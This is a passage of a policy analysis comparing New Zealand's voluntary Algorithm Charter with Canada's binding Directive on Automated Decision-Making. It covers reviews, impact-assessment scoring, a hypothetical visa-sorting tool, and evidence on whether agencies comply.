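The Charter's voluntary nature was out of scope, but the reviewers concluded that such light regulation limited how far the Charter could reassure the public. Most agencies thought there was room to move slowly towards more detailed enforcement. The reviewers agreed that some enforcement might be needed to keep public acceptance, and did not think it would necessarily hold back innovation.

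The review also found that nobody was clearly in charge of oversight. Stats NZ had created the Charter but had no formal role in checking compliance, so agencies interpreted the commitments largely on their own. Taylor Fry suggested considering an oversight body that could give advice and receive complaints. The experts noted that people had few ways to question an algorithm's part in a decision about them.

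The reviewers also put forward two milder ideas. One was a public algorithm register, updated every year. The other, which came from some of the experts, was a non-binding audit of compliance, modelled on Archives New Zealand's audits of public record-keeping. The reviewers rated all their suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease, with 5 the most important or easiest. The register scored 4 for importance and 2 for ease, and the audits scored 3 and 1. A broader suggestion to strengthen the Charter through measures such as a register scored 5 and 2. The reviewers acknowledged that these scores were subjective.

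Stats NZ was slow to respond. It briefed the statistics minister on the review in July 2022, seven months after the report's date, and said it supported the findings. When a member of the public asked for an action plan that August, Stats NZ replied that none existed or that it could not find one. It had also not finished assessing its own compliance. Staff had cancelled a workshop in August 2021 because of a Covid-19 lockdown and had only recently resumed the work. RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported the lack of a plan that September and said officials had done little to publicise the review.

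The government then included the follow-up in its commitments to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews members' progress on transparency. It promised a forum for signatories to share experience, a plan for the most important recommendations, and new guidance. The Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* rated the ambition of this commitment as low. Stats NZ delivered the forum, plan and guidance by the end of 2023, although a lack of resources limited its consultation on the plan and delayed some of the recommendations.

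The Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025) rated the commitment substantially complete, with moderate early results. The rating reflects whether officials did what they had promised, which did not include creating an oversight body, audits or a register. However, the report also noted that, as of June 2025, Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published a completed impact assessment. Agencies may have completed some privately, but nobody outside government can check those.

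Bocacao and colleagues recorded progress on the review's main suggestions in March 2026. The table below sets their findings beside Taylor Fry's ratings.

| Suggestion | Importance | Ease | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for signatories | 5 | 4 | Done; meets quarterly, but no public updates since September 2023 |
| Clearer guidance on what to include | 4 | 3 | Done, through the toolkit |
| More detailed risk tool | 3 | 3 | Done, through the toolkit |
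| Detailed guide to measuring bias | 5 | 2 | Partial; nothing equivalent for tools like ChatGPT |
| Guidance on the te ao Māori commitment | 4 | 2 | Partial; Te Kāhui Raraunga's independent work |
| Public register | 4 | 2 | Promised by 2027 |
| New forms of public participation | 4 | 2 | No visible progress |
| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | No public sign that officials have considered it |

All the completed suggestions had scored at least 3 for ease, and the rest had scored 1 or 2. Importance made less difference, since the guide to measuring bias had received the top score for importance but was not completed.

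The date of these findings is uncertain. Bocacao and colleagues headed their table "January 2025", but the text describes a search they made in December 2025, and the paper is dated 16 March 2026. The heading may be a mistake for January 2026.

They searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one stocktake covering a whole agency, the Ministry of Justice's. A keyword search can miss things, and the police had also published a stocktake by 2021. Even so, the result suggests that signatories have kept the promise of transparency unevenly, as Lumley predicted, though it cannot show whether a binding rule would have produced more transparency.

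Bocacao and colleagues argue that the Official Information Act already gives people a right to the rules and reasons behind decisions that affect them, and that agencies mainly need a single, clear set of guidance. They do not conclude that government algorithms need a new law. The 2019 report that Knott co-wrote had a different emphasis, arguing for a regulator partly because people may not know that an algorithm was involved. People who do not know this are unlikely to ask for the reasons behind a decision.

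Bocacao and colleagues support a register, which would help with that problem. They expect it to put pressure on agencies that list nothing, even without legal penalties. The Government Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central register by 2027, but describes it as a register of AI. It would not include a fixed rule that wrongly suspends 250 people's benefits a year unless officials define AI broadly.

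## How Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making differs

Canada requires its federal departments to do much of what New Zealand's agencies promise voluntarily. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the federal government is run.

The board acted under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, according to the 2021 edition of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive is an order to departments and is not legislation. A person refused a benefit can challenge the decision on ordinary legal grounds, but the Directive gives them no separate right to sue over a missing impact assessment.

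If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can respond with any measure the Act allows. The April 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also refers to a framework of consequences for institutions and individual officials, but it sets no specific penalty. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), omit the section on consequences, though the board's powers come from the Act in any case.

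Taylor Fry said in the one-year review that comparable foreign frameworks, including Canada's, are typically not binding. This is wrong about Canada, unless "binding" means only legislation. Canadian departments had been required to comply with the Directive for 20 months by the date of the review. The lawyers Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Canada Trends and Developments*, call the Directive one of the first binding rules on governments' automated decisions. The error makes a voluntary charter look like normal international practice.

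The board amended the Directive again in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on applying American AI guidance in Canada.

### Which systems the Directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025, sets five conditions. The Directive applies to a system if:

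1. one of about 97 federal institutions uses it;
2. the institution developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since;
3. it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests;
4. it replaces or assists human judgement;
5. it is in use on real cases, including in a pilot.

Canada's directive covers a system even if an official makes the final decision. It applies to software that scores an applicant or summarises a file for an officer, whether the software uses fixed rules or generative AI. This scope is broader than that of the Law Foundation project, which proposed to regulate predictive models. The directive would probably cover a computerised version of the New Zealand police's youth offending form, since people used their judgement to choose its questions.

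The Directive does not cover some important users of algorithms. The Canada Revenue Agency, whose New Zealand counterpart can take money from people automatically, is exempt because of its own legislation. The Canadian Armed Forces and independent officers of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, are also exempt. National security systems are exempt too, although the Canadian government encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

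The Directive doesn't cover older systems unless a department significantly changes them. A Canadian equivalent of New Zealand's reconviction tool, which Corrections was already using by 2003, could therefore stay outside the Directive until such a change. Departments can also ask a central review board for an exception to particular requirements.

Some fixed rules also fall outside the Directive, which does not cover software that applies straightforward criteria set out in laws or regulations, such as a minimum age. In the earlier example of suspending someone's benefit if a form is late, the software is probably exempt if regulations set the deadline and require the suspension, but probably covered if officials devised the rule using their own judgement.

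### From a questionnaire to an impact level

A department completes an algorithmic impact assessment at the start of the design phase. It repeats the assessment before launch to check that the results match the system it built, and publishes the final version on the government's open data portal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department is managing it.

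The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169. Questions about data can add up to 55 points and questions about the effects on people and the environment up to 52, so these two areas account for almost two-thirds of the maximum score. The other questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

The department then adds up its points for managing the risks, out of a maximum of 77. If it gets at least 80% of them, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level.

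Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II.

The table combines the current thresholds with some of the duties in the April 2023 edition.

| Level | Expected impact | Score | Outside experts to consult | Who can make the final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None | The system or a person | None |
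| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system or a person | None |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one | A person only | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person only | Treasury Board |

The approval rules appear to have become stricter since then. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that sells digital services to governments, reports that department heads must now approve Level II systems too.

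From Level II upwards, departments must tell people in plain language that a system will make or assist the decision. They must also publish the experts' review, a summary of it, or a description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal. At Levels III and IV, they must also publish how the system works and what data it was trained on, and explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision to anyone refused a benefit or service. At Level I, departments need only publish a general explanation of common results.

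At every level, departments must test a system for bias before launch, monitor its results, consult their lawyers and publish information on how well it meets its objectives.

The scoring is more detailed than the Charter's risk matrix, but departments still rate their own systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, this lowers the rating, so a department that knows little about software it has bought could end up with fewer duties than one that has studied its system closely. New Zealand's newer toolkit is better on this point because an "unsure" answer should lead to more scrutiny.

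Outside experts could catch some of these mistakes. In the November 2024 draft, officials proposed that peer reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system. But Level I systems need no peer review, so nobody outside the department would have to check whether a system had been wrongly scored as Level I.

### Where the Charter asks for more

The Directive is stricter on most points, but the Charter contains broader commitments to the people affected. The Canadian entries below are based on the Directive's April 2023 edition and current official guidance.

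| | The Charter | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no penalties | Mandatory for about 97 institutions |
| Definition of scope | No technical definition; signatories decide what counts | Systems that make or support administrative decisions, subject to exemptions |
| Who rates the risk | The signatory, using a matrix | The department, using a scored questionnaire |
| Publication | A clear explanation of how algorithms inform decisions, in no set format | A completed impact assessment before launch, and usually a peer review from Level II |
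| Human oversight | Explain the role people play | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| Recourse | Provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions | Tell people about any options that apply |
| Indigenous perspectives | Build in a te ao Māori perspective, in keeping with the Treaty | No specific duty |
| Community engagement | Consult the people affected | Answer questions about any consultation |
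| Upkeep | Regularly peer-review algorithms; one review of the Charter planned, after a year | Monitor systems and update impact assessments; review the Directive every two years |

The biggest difference is that the Charter calls for a Māori perspective in how agencies develop and use algorithms, while the April 2023 edition of the Directive does not mention Indigenous people. Neither do the changes to its main clauses that officials proposed in November 2024. The May 2026 guidance on the questionnaire refers to "equity-denied groups" and says departments should involve their diversity specialists. From Level II, departments must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for assessing how a policy affects different groups. This could reveal that a system treats Indigenous applicants worse than others, but officials can complete the analysis without giving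 Indigenous people any say in the system's design.

That promise is useful only to the extent that agencies understand it, and the one-year review found that many did not know what it meant in practice. Canada's narrower duty is easier to carry out and to check.

The Charter also calls for more consultation. The Canadian questionnaire has four questions about consultation, worth 10 of the 77 points for managing risk. A department needs 62 points to earn the 15% deduction, so it could earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the remaining questions are worth 67.

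The Directive requires a department to give people "any applicable recourse options", so where none exist the department has nothing to provide. Lumley noticed the same weakness in New Zealand's draft Charter, and officials there later fixed it. In their November 2024 draft, Canadian officials proposed a stronger rule that would require departments to make sure the options were timely, effective and easy to use.

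### A tool that sorts visa applications

Suppose each country's immigration agency wants software to sort 100,000 visitor visa applications a year. The software learns from past cases which applications are straightforward. Officers decide those within two weeks and take three months over the rest. The software never refuses anyone, but it wrongly sends 2,000 people a year to the slow queue, and some of them miss a wedding or a funeral as a result.

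Canada's Directive clearly covers the tool. The Government of Canada lists decisions about entry to the country as administrative decisions, and includes software that sorts applications using criteria a machine has worked out. The Directive also protects people who are neither Canadian nor in Canada.

If the tool has a raw score of 90 and the department earns too few points to get the deduction, the tool is at Level III. The department must then obtain an outside review, test for bias, train its staff, tell applicants about the software and get approval from its head. An officer must make the final decision on every application. If the department earned the deduction, the tool would be at Level II, and the Directive would not require an officer to make the final decision. The department would have to update the impact assessment before letting the software approve the easy cases by itself.

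The public could read the impact assessment and the review. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool used on employment insurance claims is 20 pages long. It gives the tool's score of 30, which put the tool at Level I, and describes safeguards such as random manual checks. An applicant who read a similar document about the visa tool would learn how the tool worked in general, but not necessarily why it had put their application in the slow queue.

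**In New Zealand**, the agency would have no duties under the Charter unless it had signed it. A signatory would first rate the tool on the risk matrix, which covers only harm to New Zealanders. Most of the 2,000 people delayed would be foreigners overseas, so the agency could leave them out. It might count a New Zealander whose partner missed their wedding, but could still rate the overall impact as low, which would make applying the Charter optional.

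The newer toolkit would probably lead the agency to a full impact assessment, because the software informs decisions about people's opportunities. But the agency could choose not to use the toolkit, or could complete the questionnaire and keep the results private. There is no central register yet, so outsiders might have to request information about the software, and they might not know it exists.

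If the Canadian department did nothing, it would be breaking a government order. An office in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is responsible for overseeing compliance, and the board could act. Someone would still have to notice, since the software would sort applications just as well without a published impact assessment. In New Zealand, a signatory that did nothing might be breaking a public promise, but no office is responsible for checking. Applicants could complain to the Ombudsman or the Privacy Commissioner if they found out. In either country, applicants in the slow queue might not find out, because they could assume that the agency was busy.

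### How well the binding rules work

Canada's official reviews suggest that departments have not always followed the Directive as intended. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of impact assessment releases among the problems. After that review, the board amended the Directive in April 2023 to require departments to publish both the peer review and the impact assessment before a system goes into use.

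A fourth review began in 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists increasing and verifying compliance among its aims. Officials proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system met the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Five years after the Directive took effect, the Secretariat evidently still wanted a better way to check whether departments were complying.

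Canada's AI register, which the government released in November 2025, does not show how many systems should have a published impact assessment, so a researcher could not calculate a compliance rate from the register alone. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal institutions. They found that 86% were for internal use, to make the government more efficient. Many of these may not affect anyone's rights or interests, and some systems were still in development. The Directive also covers rule-based software that an AI register might leave out.

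Das and colleagues also criticised the register's entries, which describe what a system does, who built it and what data it uses, but include little about how staff use their discretion, are trained or handle uncertain results. They concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but get little help in challenging its decisions. The researchers studied only the entries, so the departments may have better safeguards than the register shows. New Zealand's promised register could have the same problem.

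Canadian departments have published completed impact assessments, while in June 2025 Stats NZ knew of no New Zealand agency that had. This is the best evidence that binding rules work better, but other differences between the two countries could explain part of the gap. Canadian departments have a central office to help them and a website on which to publish, and they have had to complete assessments since 2020, more than three years before New Zealand's toolkit came out. The published assessments also show only that departments followed a procedure. To find out whether the rules made decisions fairer, researchers would have to compare error rates and the treatment of different groups before and after departments applied them.

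New Zealand could copy the central office and the website without making the Charter compulsory. That would help agencies that want to publish their impact assessments but lack the staff or expertise. Other agencies could still keep theirs private.
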